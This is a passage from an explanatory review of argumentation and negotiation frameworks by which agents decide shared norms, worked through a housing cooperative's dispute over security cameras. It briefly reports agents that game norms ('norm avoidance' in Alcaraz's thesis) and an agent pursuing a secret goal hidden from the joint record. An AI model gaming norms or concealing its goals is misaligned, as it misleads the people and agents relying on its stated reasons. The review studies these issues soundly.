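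The framework also has a consent rule, under which the smoker's agreement to the disclosure would undercut the privacy argument, however strong that argument was. The partner's argument would then stand, and the assistant would tell the partner.

### One resident against ten

Suppose the cooperative has eleven residents. One lives opposite a door where a neighbour wants a camera, and has a privacy objection of strength 3. The other ten each have a safety argument of strength 2 for adopting the revision, and all the limits are 2 again. The privacy objection defeats each safety argument, and none of them defeats it. The cooperative therefore rejects the revision, although ten of the eleven residents favour it.

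Marcos-Vidal and colleagues designed the framework to evaluate one action at a time, but this example applies it to a norm. In one respect a norm suits Scanlon's test better than a single action does, because the test concerns principles for general regulation. But the strength given to each reason then has to cover everything that happens while the norm is in force. The resident opposite the camera would appear in its recordings every day, while most of the other ten may never have a burglary. The framework uses one number for each reason and has no separate term for probability, so the cooperative would have to decide how a small risk of a serious loss compares with a smaller but certain loss.

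Small changes to the case show what the verdict depends on.

| Change to the case | One against one | Head count |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reject | Adopt |
| A thousand residents, not ten, have safety reasons of strength 2 | Reject | Adopt |
| One of the ten has a safety reason of strength 3 | No verdict | Adopt |
| One of the ten has a safety reason of strength 4 | Adopt | Adopt |
| Masking the picture lowers the privacy objection to 1 | Adopt | Adopt |

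Only the strongest reason on each side matters. If the strongest reasons are equal, they defeat each other and the grounded extension contains neither decision. The framework has no rule for breaking the tie. The same would happen in another case from Politika, in which a sailor can reach only one of two sinking islands before the tide covers them. One person is on the first island and two are on the second. All three have the same reason to want rescue, so the framework couldn't determine which island the sailor should go to.

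Refusing to add up reasons is also less convincing in the camera case than in the World Cup case, because the ten residents' reasons are nearly as strong as the objection, while each viewer loses only a few minutes of football. Some philosophers hold a Relevance View, which says that lesser claims can add up if they are close enough in strength to the greatest one. In a doctoral thesis, van Gils (2019) finds that every version of this view works only when there are at most two groups of competing claimants. The cooperative would have a third group if some residents objected to higher fees.

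### Comparing strengths between people

The value filter compares a person's weights only with that person's own limits. If a resident raised all their weights and limits by one point, the same propositions would pass. The contractualist framework compares one person's weight with another's, so the same shift can reverse the verdict. It therefore assumes that a 3 from the resident opposite the camera means more than a 2 from a neighbour who fears burglars. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues don't defend this assumption, though they concede that the link between their ordering of arguments and reasonable rejection is still informal.

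The comparison also rewards exaggeration. One supporter of the cameras could change the outcome for everyone by raising their safety reason from 2 to 4, whereas a head count would give them only one vote. If each side had a member who reported the highest number on the scale, the framework would give no verdict. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that agents could manipulate the weights, but expect that in practice system designers would usually assign them or infer them from the context. This would stop residents from exaggerating, but would give whoever assigned the numbers great influence over the result.

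The restriction to generic reasons suggests a better arrangement for the cooperative. Before anyone knows where the cameras will go, the members could agree on strengths for positions instead of people, such as living opposite a camera or having had a burglary. A resident could then dispute which position they are in, but couldn't raise the strength assigned to it. The framework would then reflect less of how each person sees their own situation, and the members might not agree on the strengths.

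Marcos-Vidal and colleagues list further limitations. The framework gives a verdict in one step, without letting people revise their positions in response to one another, and it doesn't account for the cumulative effect of a series of decisions. It can't identify a value that its designers left out. Reasoning in ASPIC+ is computationally hard in general, so they suggest using a language model to construct only the arguments a situation needs. They have not yet analysed how much computation the framework itself requires.

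Given these problems, one-against-one comparison is a poor substitute for a vote on the cameras, but it can show when a majority is about to override the strongest objection. The cooperative could then look for an amendment, such as the masking requirement, before deciding.

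## How agents carry out the check together

The methods described so far all start from a complete set of arguments. At a members' meeting, people hear arguments one at a time and may change their minds as they do. A protocol is a set of rules for such an exchange, and the cooperative's protocol would have to specify:

- who may propose a revision, or an amendment to one;
- which moves members may make at each point, such as proposing, objecting, agreeing or passing;
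- what members have to disclose, for example their reasons but not their rankings of values;
- when the exchange ends, and which norm applies if it ends without agreement.

These rules can change the outcome even if everyone's values stay the same. If the meeting ends as soon as a majority agrees, it may end before the one member who knows about the grant has spoken.

### Deliberation and negotiation

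Participants in a deliberation look for the best way to pursue a shared goal, while participants in a negotiation each seek the best deal for themselves. A neighbour who agrees to the cameras in return for a parking space is negotiating, so others can't tell from the agreement whether the cameras fit that neighbour's values.

Joseph and Prakken (2009) say in *Coherence-Driven Argumentation to Norm Consensus* that the reasons behind a norm should ideally be public because a norm binds everyone in the society, whereas an argument in a negotiation only has to persuade the person who hears it. Their agents therefore build a shared record of the problem as they argue.

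### Agreement through coherence

Joseph and Prakken's two agents judge a norm by how well it coheres with their beliefs and goals. Each agent's beliefs, goals and norms form a graph. A link between two items has a weight from −1 to 1, positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. The agent divides the items into accepted and rejected. A division satisfies a positive link if both items are on the same side, and a negative link if they are on opposite sides. A division's strength is the sum of the absolute weights of its satisfied links, divided by the total number of links. The agent looks for the strongest division.

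Suppose a member of the cooperative is considering a duty to erase recordings. The duty supports the goal of privacy with a weight of 0.5 and conflicts with the goal of keeping evidence for the police, with a weight of −0.8. Accepting the duty and privacy but rejecting the evidence goal satisfies both links, for a strength of (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. Accepting all three satisfies only the first link, for a strength of 0.25. Swapping the accepted and rejected sides never changes the strength, so the member needs another criterion to choose between them. Joseph and Prakken suggest, as one option, accepting the side with the intuitively obvious propositions.

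The agents also generate the norms they discuss. Each agent has social goals, which are things it considers good for the society. If it believes an action would achieve one of these goals, it derives an obligation to perform the action. If it believes the action would frustrate one, it derives an obligation not to perform it. Different ways of achieving the same goal count as conflicting, so that the agents don't make all of them compulsory.

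The dialogue begins with goals that both agents accept, and the first move must propose a norm for one of these goals. Every argument adds its premises and conclusion to a joint graph. Each later move must strengthen the speaker's position in that graph, make the speaker's first proposal for a goal under discussion, or adopt a norm that the other agent proposed. Once a speaker has the stronger position, the turn passes to the other agent. The dialogue ends in agreement when the agents have addressed all the initial goals and their strongest positions contain the same norms.

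In the worked example, two agents discuss how often people may reply in an online forum. The first proposes letting a moderator decide, for efficiency and fairness. The second has a secret goal of keeping a certain person from becoming moderator. It proposes one reply per person, which would also be efficient and would encourage better contributions. The first objects that discussions would then cover less material. When the second agent adds this objection to its graph, the one-reply rule and the secret goal are both rejected in the strongest division, so the second agent adopts the first agent's norm.

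This establishes that two agents agree, each on the basis of its own goals. It doesn't test the norm against the values of the forum's other users. The second agent's secret goal also affects what it proposes and accepts but never appears in the joint graph, so the public reasons may be incomplete. The agents also generate only obligations, so in the cooperative's case they could propose a duty to erase recordings, but not the permission to film that the revision is mainly about.

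### Exchanging value-based arguments

In Black and Atkinson's *Agreeing what to do*, two agents can agree on an action without sharing or combining their value orderings. Each agent has its own full ordering of values and its own transition system, which contains what it knows about the effects of actions. An action is agreeable to an agent if at least one argument for it is acceptable under the agent's value ordering. The agent considers both the arguments it can construct and those the other agent has asserted.

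After one agent opens the dialogue, they take turns, and each makes the first of these moves that it can:

1. Agree to an action that the other agent has proposed or just agreed to, if it is agreeable.
2. Assert an argument for an agreeable action.
3. Assert an argument against a proposed action that is not agreeable.
4. Make a move to close the dialogue.

The dialogue succeeds when both agree to the same action in consecutive moves, and fails when both move to close it.

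Suppose two members of the cooperative both rank safety above privacy. The second has thought only about privacy and argues for keeping the ban. The first replies that cameras would deter burglars, and this safety argument defeats the privacy argument under the second member's own ordering. The second agrees to the revision, then the first does, and the dialogue ends. If the second member had ranked privacy first and known no other arguments, both would have moved to close the dialogue, and the ban would presumably have stayed in force.

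The protocol assumes that the agents have already settled any disputes about the facts, such as whether the grant exists. The result can depend on how someone words an objection, because Black and Atkinson treat a reason against an action as a one-way attack and a reason for a different action as a mutual one. For example, the objection that leaked recordings would help burglars defeats the safety argument for cameras if it is worded as a reason against the revision. If it is worded as a reason to keep the ban, the two arguments attack each other, and a member who ranks safety first would agree to either option.

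In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) simulated these dialogues to test whether exchanging arguments improves the outcome. They compared the dialogue with a simple procedure in which two agents look for an action that both already find agreeable, without exchanging arguments. They varied the numbers of values and actions from two to ten, and the number of arguments from two to the maximum possible. Each agent received half the arguments and a random ordering of values. They ran each combination 1,000 times, for about 1.8 million runs in total.

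To score an outcome, Black and Bentley pooled both agents' arguments and asked whether each agent would still find the action agreeable. The outcome scored 3 if both would, 2 if only one would, 1 if neither would, and 0 if the agents had failed to agree on an action.

The procedure without arguments failed in more than half of the runs, while up to 90% of dialogues succeeded, depending on the settings. The procedure without arguments produced a better outcome than the dialogue in less than 3% of runs. But when there were only two actions, the methods tied more often than the dialogue won. The cooperative has two options, so a dialogue may help it less than it did on average in these runs, unless members also propose amendments.

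The scoring also ranks agreement above no agreement, even when both agents would reject the agreed norm if they knew all the arguments. This makes sense for colleagues who have to eat somewhere tonight, but less for the cooperative, which already has a norm to fall back on. When more than about 80% of the possible arguments were in play (95% with only two values), a successful outcome was likely to be one that neither agent would have accepted with full information.

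Black and Atkinson's dialogue tests an action only against the two participants' values, using only the arguments they happen to exchange. A score of 3 in the simulation is a better test, because the agreement must hold when all the available arguments are considered. Black and Bentley caution that randomly generated disputes may not resemble real ones, in which arguments against an action might be more or less common than arguments for it.

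### Revising a norm offer by offer

*Nova* treats the choice of norms as a negotiation. In this system, which Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) presented in *Nova*, agents exchange offers, and each offer is a set of norms. A norm has a type (commitment, prohibition or authorisation), the party it applies to, the party they answer to, a condition, and an action or outcome. An agent responds to an offer by revising one of these parts. Applied to the cooperative's ban on cameras, the revisions could be:

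- a change of type, so that the cooperative authorises households to film instead of prohibiting it;
- a change of condition, so that only households that erase their recordings have this authorisation;
- a change of party, so that it covers only households on the ground floor.

Each agent gives its values weights that add up to 1. The score of a revision is the total weight of the values it serves better, minus the total weight of those it serves worse. If a hospital gave privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3, narrowing access to patients' records from a whole government agency to one officer would score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Each agent builds a graph of revisions with positive scores and uses it to choose a counteroffer. Its first offers are demanding, and it concedes more as the deadline approaches. It accepts an offer that scores at least as high as the one it would make next.

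Aydoğan and colleagues tested *Nova* with 16 computer science students. The students negotiated for a government agency that wanted access to patients' records, while the software negotiated for the hospital. Seven students had the challenging task of obtaining unrestricted access. The other nine could settle for access by a single officer in national security cases. The researchers compared *Nova* with a baseline agent that conceded one step at a time regardless of the time left and chose at random between offers at the same level.

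| Measure | Challenging task: *Nova* / baseline | Easier task: *Nova* / baseline | Significant at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the two parties (0 to 1) | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.33 | Neither task |
| Rounds needed | 8.71 / 11 | 8.56 / 9.78 | Neither task |
| Rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.43 / 3.71 | 7.78 / 4.56 | Easier task only |
| Collaboration (7-point scale) | 4.50 / 3.21 | 4.78 / 3.33 | Easier task only |
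| Transparency (7-point scale) | 4.86 / 4.71 | 4.78 / 4.00 | Easier task only |

The paper's abstract reports that *Nova* reaches better agreements faster than the baseline. On average it did, and the differences in the parties' scores are large, but with so few participants they could be due to chance (p = 0.08 and 0.09). Part of the gap in scores comes from failed negotiations, since three students in each group reached no agreement with the baseline. The evidence that *Nova* is faster is weaker still. The students' ratings give firmer support, but only on the easier task.

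The experiment doesn't show that the agreed norms fit anybody's values, because the students received their priorities in the instructions and Aydoğan and colleagues calculated the agency's score from them. The patients whose records were at stake had no representative of their own, only a hospital that was supposed to care about privacy. *Nova* could still help the cooperative find amendments, because its revisions can produce norms that neither side had considered at the start.

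### Combining the norms of several stakeholders

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes the Jiminy advisor, which recommends what a device should do when the people and institutions it affects disagree. The advisor represents each stakeholder by a separate set of norms and combines these sets using argumentation.

In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders' norms and the home's observations lead to five arguments:

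- The law requires the home to alert the police, which promotes legality and health.
- The parents want the home to tell them and leave the police out, which promotes responsibility, autonomy and health.
- The manufacturer doesn't want to report customers, which promotes privacy and the customers' good.
- The teenager claims that smoking for medical purposes isn't illegal behaviour.
- The home has observed that the smoking is recreational.

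The observation defeats the teenager's claim. The law's argument conflicts with those of the parents and the manufacturer, which leaves two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. This version first finds the extensions and then compares the sets of values they promote, whereas a value-based argumentation framework uses values to cancel attacks.

Liao and colleagues rank the values, from highest to lowest, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the customers' good and health. Under their "democratic" principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Only the set that supports alerting the police contains legality, so the home alerts them. Under their "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if every value in it ranks at least as high as some value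 in the other. Both sets contain health, which ranks last, so each is at least as good as the other and the home reaches no decision.

The recommendation therefore depends on a ranking that the stakeholders didn't choose. If autonomy ranked first, the democratic principle would lead to the police not being involved. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given. They expect certification authorities to supply it, although users might set their own for devices that can't do much harm. They list the choice of ranking as an open problem and suggest it may need another layer of argument.

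The later version, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), depends less on a fixed ranking and tries three methods in turn. The advisor first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments together already settle the matter. If not, it combines the norms themselves, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder could construct alone. In the paper's smart speaker example, the manufacturer's norms include that a company registered in Norway is doing business there legally. Under the law's norms, such a company must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Only the two together yield a duty for the manufacturer to comply, which conflicts with its norm of collecting certain data without permission. If the dilemma remains, the advisor applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in that context.

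Jiminy tests whether an action fits the norms that stakeholders have put forward, which may differ from the values of the people they represent. The smart-home example treats the family as one stakeholder, even though the parents and the teenager disagree. Jiminy also chooses a single action under existing norms, so to use it for the cameras, the cooperative would have to treat adopting the revision as the action. Alcaraz's March 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on Jiminy to supervise agents that learn by trial and error. It also examines "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game the norms.

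### Changing rules while the system runs

A system that operates continuously can't always stop for its designers to rewrite the rules. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes how agents can change the rules of an activity while it is going on. The main example is a protocol for sharing a resource. At any point, agents can start a second, higher-level protocol to decide whether to change its rules, a third to change the rules of the second, and so on. In the example they decide by voting, but they could use argumentation or negotiation instead.

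Under the specification, an agent without the power to propose a change can still attempt to do so, but the attempt doesn't start the procedure. Artikis also evaluates each proposal by its effect on the system's utility, and restricts the adoption of proposals that fail. This evaluation can prevent damaging changes, but it doesn't test whether a change fits the members' values.

Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, propose that the agents that live under the norms start the process. An agent can ask for a change because, for example, complying with a norm causes conflicts or breaking it is repeatedly the rational choice. A specialised agent called a synthesizer then drafts a new norm and presents it to the other synthesizers, who may require it to defend the draft. They can also have the draft revised. A set percentage of them must agree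 before the draft goes to a final authority called the Oracle, which may include a human, for approval or rejection.

This division of work lets agents with little reasoning ability seek a change, since they only have to fill in a template. But they don't take part in the discussion, and only synthesizers can read it. Morris-Martin and colleagues considered giving the others read-only access, but worried that those agents would then need to be able to follow the debate. The synthesizers' approval shows that a group of experts agrees, and the members' values enter only through their complaints. The work is a position paper with no experiment.

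### Language-model agents that write their own rules

Since 2025, researchers have also run experiments in which agents based on language models write and change rules in ordinary language or code. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules that agents adopted by vote with rules from an automated search. In the voting method, six agents started without rules. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, which the agents accepted or rejected by majority vote. In the search method, sets of rules were tested in advance and the best one was imposed on the agents. The researchers ran both methods, and a control without rules, in three simulated settings.

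The outcome score combined productivity, survival and harm, and could reach about 0.60. The searched rules scored 0.139 higher than the voted ones in a world where agents gather resources, and 0.096 higher in a public goods game, where agents put tokens into a pool that the game multiplies and shares out equally. In a trading game, the difference was not significant. The researchers then lowered the multiplier in the public goods game without changing the searched rules, which required agents to contribute everything and to punish those who didn't.

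| Pool multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Searched rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, every contribution destroys value, and the searched rules went from best to worst. The voting agents could see the multiplier and adopted rules that suited it. This is a reason to let those who live under a norm revise it, at least when conditions change.

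Niranjani and colleagues report that in 30 runs, the voting agents never proposed paying to punish others. They attribute this to reluctance to penalise fellow members, but they didn't test that explanation. The agents weren't opposed to all penalties, since one of their rules took 5% from anyone who contributed too little. All the runs used the same language model, so the results might differ with another.

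In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language-model agents share a fishery that collapses if they catch too much. They discuss possible laws, write them as short programs and vote. A software checker tests each proposal before the vote and returns faulty ones for correction. In one condition, where fishing couldn't support all five agents, the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, and then voted them down. The votes alone don't establish whether the agents misjudged the danger or rejected the sacrifice, and only the second reason would mean that the law conflicted with their values.

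Other experiments give agents different incentives. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents propose rules for four dilemmas in AI governance, justify them and vote, over five rounds per dilemma. An agent earns ten points if its proposal wins and five if it ties, and it may vote for itself. This gives it a reason to seek a win whether or not its rule is better, which makes the game closer to a contest than a deliberation. *Law in Silico* (2025) uses a language model as the legislator. At set intervals, the model collects the agents' lawsuits, assesses whether existing laws protect the agents' interests, and adds, changes or removes laws.

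A vote or a central model makes the decision in all four studies, and none of these procedures compares a rule with each agent's ordering of values. The cooperative could have language models draft amendments and arguments, then use a value-based framework to work out which of them each member would accept.

### Absent members, withheld arguments and unequal skill

The people a norm affects are rarely all present. Cameras in the corridors would also film subtenants, visitors and whoever moves in next year. Jiminy represents absent stakeholders with "avatars", sets of norms that the stakeholders supply in advance. The norms are public, so others can challenge them. But the stakeholders have to predict which situations will matter, and Liao and colleagues accept that this limits what Jiminy can handle. Future residents can't supply norms, so someone else would have to write their avatar, and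 that person might choose norms for their own convenience.

Withheld arguments can lead to a bad agreement even when nobody is dishonest. Under Black and Atkinson's strategy, an agent argues for actions it finds agreeable and against those it doesn't, so it never mentions an objection to a proposal it supports. Suppose a member who ranks safety first knows that the cameras would record visitors but finds this acceptable. That member wouldn't mention the recording, and a neighbour who ranks privacy first might agree to the revision without knowing about it. The cooperative could reduce this risk by asking all members to submit every argument they know, including those that don't persuade them. It could then check the agreement against the pooled arguments, as Black and Bentley did in their simulation.

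Liao and colleagues (2019) point out that a stakeholder who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage. Collecting sealed submissions and opening them all at the same time would remove that advantage.

Some members are also better at arguing than others. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) stresses that argumentation works only if agents can connect arguments causally and reason about what supports or refutes them. In Joseph and Prakken's protocol, for example, an agent that can't find a move to strengthen its position may have little choice but to adopt the other agent's norm, even if a good reply exists. Black and Bentley avoided the related problem of unequal knowledge by giving each agent half the arguments, and they expect an uneven split to change the results substantially.

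As a remedy, the cooperative could borrow from Morris-Martin and colleagues' synthesizers and offer each member someone to help turn a complaint into an argument and look for replies to objections. The synthesizers also decide which proposals go ahead, but the helpers shouldn't, because members who argue badly would then lose their say in the decision as well.

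## What the frameworks assume about values

To check the camera revision, the cooperative labels each argument with one value and asks each member to rank safety, privacy and affordability. This keeps the check simple, but it relies on seven assumptions:

- The list of values is complete.
- Each argument promotes exactly one value.
- Members agree on which value an argument promotes.
- Each member ranks every value above or below every other.
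- A member's ranking is the same in every context.
- Only the order of the values matters, and not how far a norm promotes or demotes them.
- Nobody's values change during the check.

Each of the seven assumptions can fail in a dispute as small as this one, and a failure can reverse a member's verdict. Researchers have developed variants of the frameworks that drop some of these assumptions, but most of the variants require more information from the members.

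### What belongs on the list

Researchers don't agree on what a value is, which makes it hard to say when a list of values is complete. *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* (2025), by Morgan and Wyner, covers 57 articles and finds that authors often use the word without defining it. The closest to a consensus definition is "abstract principles that guide behaviour". Some authors treat values as standards for comparing states of the world, and others as broad goals that motivate people. The review lists 36 articles that represent values as named objects, as the cooperative does, and 12 that use functions, which typically return a number for a state or an action. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), Osman and d'Inverno wrote that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values, and offered one based on social psychology.

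Leaving a value off the list can change the verdict. Suppose the grant is in place and a member objects that cameras would make neighbours treat one another as suspects. The objection promotes trust, but the cooperative's list doesn't include trust, so the modeller files it under privacy. The member ranks trust first, safety second and privacy last. The objection therefore fails against the safety argument for cameras, and in the model the member supports the revision. If the objection were labelled as trust, it would defeat the safety argument and the member would oppose the revision.

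The cooperative can fix this by adding trust as a fourth value. The number of possible orderings rises from 6 to 24, but each member only has to decide where trust belongs in their existing ordering.

The cooperative would do better with a short list of values in its members' own words, which anyone can add to, than with a ready-made list. Many of the reviewed articles draw on Schwartz's theory, which in its original form has ten values: security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity. The position paper *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* claims that any reason people give to justify their behaviour can be related to one of these. But privacy and affordability are not among the ten, so the cooperative would have to translate them, and members might disagree about whether privacy is a kind of security or a kind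 of self-direction. Morgan and Wyner add that many articles use only some of the ten, which may undermine the theory because the values depend on one another. For example, benevolence conflicts with power, while conformity and security can be compatible.

### Arguments that promote several values

Cameras might also lower the building's insurance premium. The argument for them would then promote affordability as well as safety, and the rule for defeat would no longer give a clear answer. For a member who ranks affordability first, privacy second and safety third, one of the argument's values ranks above privacy and the other ranks below it.

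One remedy is to split the argument into two, one for each value. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues do something similar when they derive a separate reason for each value that a proposition affects. But splitting can't represent a member who thinks the two reasons justify the cameras only when combined.

Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, keep the argument whole. They assign to each value the set of arguments that promote it, and an argument can belong to several sets or to none. The claim that a grant covers the cost of the checks could belong to none, so it wouldn't need a special value for facts. A statement such as "safety outranks privacy" now compares two sets of arguments, and it can mean three things:

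- every argument for safety outranks every argument for privacy, which is what Bench-Capon's framework implies;
- at least one argument for safety outranks every argument for privacy;
- every argument for safety outranks at least one argument for privacy.

Once a member has chosen a meaning, an algorithm looks for a ranking of the arguments that satisfies all of the member's statements. An attack then succeeds unless its target ranks above the attacking argument.

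Sometimes no such ranking exists, even though the member's ordering of values is coherent. An abstract example from Kaci and van der Torre can be applied to a choice among three options for the corridors.

| Argument for | Values it promotes |
|---|---|
| Cameras | Safety and affordability |
| Better locks | Safety and privacy |
| No change | Affordability and privacy |

Suppose a member ranks safety first, affordability second and privacy third, and uses the second meaning. For safety to outrank affordability, some argument for safety must outrank both the argument for cameras and the argument for no change. The argument for cameras can't outrank itself, so the argument for locks must outrank it. For affordability to outrank privacy, some argument for affordability must outrank both the argument for locks and the argument for no change. By the same reasoning, the argument for cameras must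 outrank the argument for locks, which contradicts the earlier result. The other two meanings also lead to contradictions.

In such cases Kaci and van der Torre rank all the arguments equally and leave better solutions to further research. With equal ranks, every attack succeeds, so the member's ordering has no effect on the result. A member in this position would probably compare how much safer, cheaper or more private each option is, and an ordering doesn't contain that information.

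### Different labels for the same argument

In a value-based framework, every audience uses the same labels for which value each argument promotes. That doesn't suit the neighbour who thinks cameras protect privacy by deterring people from looking through the post. For that neighbour, the arguments for and against the cameras both promote privacy, so they defeat each other however the neighbour ranks the values. If the cooperative uses its own labels and the neighbour ranks privacy first, the check counts the neighbour as an opponent of cameras, even though the neighbour may want one.

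The cooperative can evaluate each member's arguments with that member's own labels. This needs no new theory because each evaluation concerns only one person. The cooperative can still count the verdicts, but it cannot combine the orderings. Whether people would choose the same labels is an empirical question.

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* suggests a way to make such differences visible. It represents a value by concrete goals, and each agent can have its own goals for the same value. One resident's goal for privacy might be that nobody has a record of when they come home, while another's might be that nobody touches their post. Once both goals are written down, the cooperative can list them as two values, and the members can rank them separately.

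### Gaps in the ordering

People often can't say which of two values matters more to them. Morgan and Wyner cite six articles that allow partial orderings, which leave some pairs unranked, and three that require total ones. A method needs a default for unranked pairs, and the choice of default can determine the outcome.

Kaci and van der Torre compare two methods. The optimistic method ranks each argument as high as the member's statements allow, and the pessimistic method ranks it as low as they allow. Suppose there is no grant, and a member states only that safety outranks privacy. As before, A is the safety argument for the revision, B is the privacy objection, and C is the objection about fees.

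| Method | Ranking of the arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | A and C above B | A and C defeat each other, so there is no verdict |
| Pessimistic | A above B and C | A defeats both objections, so the member supports the revision |

The pessimistic method treats the member as if they had ranked safety above affordability, though they never did. The optimistic method is more cautious here, but Kaci and van der Torre show that it can also accept more arguments than the pessimistic one.

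Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, fill the gaps at random. If two values are equally important, their method gives each an even chance of being ranked higher. If two values are unrelated, it draws random numbers to decide which counts for more. This avoids a systematic bias, but the choice of norm may then depend on chance, and such a choice is poor evidence that the norm fits anyone's values. Their later method, in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, allows ties but not unranked pairs, because these would require arbitrary assumptions.

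The cooperative would do better to work out which gaps could change the verdict and ask the member about those. In this example, it only needs to know whether the member ranks safety above affordability.

### Priorities that depend on context

A member may put safety first in the week after a burglary and privacy first the rest of the time. Representing this in a value-based framework takes only a small change, which is giving the member two value orderings. *Disagree and Commit* notes that the orderings can represent perspectives within a single agent as well as different agents.

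But a different ordering can't explain every change between contexts. Sadowski and Chudziak studied when it can. They start from a record of which attacks succeed in each context, and ask whether one assignment of values to arguments, with a separate ordering for each context, could reproduce it exactly. They prove that this is possible if and only if the arguments can be divided into groups, each standing for one value, that meet four conditions:

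1. Within a group, every attack succeeds in every context, because a value can't outrank itself.
2. In any one context, all attacks from one group on another have the same outcome, because an ordering compares values and not individual attacks.
3. If two groups attack each other, attacks succeed in exactly one direction in each context.
4. The preferences that the outcomes imply within a context don't form a cycle.

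The algorithm starts with each argument in its own group and merges groups only when the conditions require it. It either finds suitable groups or shows that none exist. It runs in polynomial time, so it remains practical for large frameworks.

Sadowski and Chudziak illustrate this with four arguments. Arguments w and x attack each other, x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x. All five attacks succeed in the first context, and all but x's attack on y succeed in the second.

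In the first context, x defeats y, y defeats z and z defeats x. If these arguments promoted different values, the preferences would form a cycle, so all three must promote the same value. But then x's attack on y would also have to succeed in the second context, where it fails. So no assignment of values fits both contexts. Each context is easy to explain alone. In the first, all the arguments could share one value. In the second, y's value could rank above z's, with the shared value of w and x below both.

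Values can explain only a small share of random records with five arguments in a single context, and that share falls much further as contexts are added. Sadowski and Chudziak checked every possible case for three arguments and up to three contexts, and drew 200,000 random cases for each larger combination.

| Arguments | One context | Two contexts | Three contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.9% | 10.5% | 1.51% |
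| 4 | 20.3% | 0.52% | 0.009% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.003% | Below 0.002% |

These percentages come from a setup that Sadowski and Chudziak describe as "a null model, not a model of applications". Every attack in it is equally likely to show any pattern of success and failure, so the percentages do not describe real debates.

A single pair of arguments that attack each other shows why the figures fall so quickly. Values can explain the outcomes if exactly one attack succeeds in each context, or if both succeed in every context. If each outcome is random, the chance of this is 3/4 with one context but 5/16 with two. Someone weighing "adopt" against "reject" will usually think that one side wins, so values could explain the judgements of a much higher share of real members. Still, adding contexts restricts what values can explain, so the cooperative shouldn't assume that a member's judgements change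 because their priorities do.

If a member's judgements fail the test, the cooperative can still use the recorded attacks to evaluate the arguments separately in each context. It would know which arguments the member accepts after a burglary and which in an ordinary week, but it couldn't explain the difference by an ordering of values.

Considering context can also lead to a different revision. Sadowski and Chudziak distinguish arguments accepted in every context from those accepted in only some. If most members accept the argument for cameras only after a burglary, the cooperative could permit them for three months after each break-in instead of all year.

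### Scoring norms by the values they support

An ordering of values does not show how much a proposal promotes or harms each one. A member who ranks safety first has to prefer the safety argument to the privacy objection, even if the cameras would prevent one bicycle theft in ten years and film the neighbours every day. Scores can represent the difference between that small gain in safety and the larger loss of privacy.

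Serramia and colleagues use scores to select norms from a list of candidates. The decision-maker rates how strongly each norm supports each value, from −1 for total demotion to 1 for total promotion. The method converts the ranking of values into weights, multiplies each rating by the weight of its value and adds up the results. It then looks for the set with the highest total among those with no incompatible or redundant norms. It can also take into account the cost of the norms and how many of the candidates they represent.

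In experiments with values, standard software typically took about seven seconds for 1,000 candidate norms and less than four minutes for 5,000. That is fast enough for large consultations. The French website *Parlement et Citoyens*, where citizens help draft laws, had gathered 1,411 proposals by November 2017.

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* gives an example of how to set the weights. The lowest value gets a weight of 1, and each higher value gets 1 more than the sum of the weights below it. For a member who ranks safety first, privacy second and affordability third, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. Suppose this member rates the camera revision, with and without the duty to mask everything beyond the owner's doorstep, as follows.

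| Value | Weight | Revision as proposed | Revision with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Affordability | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total score | | −0.5 | 0.3 |

If keeping the ban scores 0, the member rejects the original revision and supports the amended one. In a value-based argumentation framework, this member would support both versions because safety ranks first.

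The result depends on the weights, and many sets of weights fit the same ordering of values. In the paper's example, agents in a game find garbage blocking their path. A duty to clean it up rates 0.4 for civility and −0.5 for timeliness. A duty to clean up all visible garbage rates 0.5 and −1, and permission to kick garbage out of the way rates −1 and 1. Civility ranks above timeliness, so the weights are 2 and 1 and the scores are 0.3, 0 and −1. The method therefore selects the duty to clean up garbage that blocks the path. If civility had a weight above 5 and timeliness stayed at 1, the duty to clean up all visible garbage would win, although the ordering would be the same. The paper acknowledges that "there is no universal relevance function", meaning there is no single correct way to turn a ranking into weights.

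Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar criticise their own earlier scores in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). They point out that people find it hard to put numbers on how far a norm promotes a value, and that converting judgements into numbers can introduce errors and biases. The scores can also favour a value simply because many norms support it.

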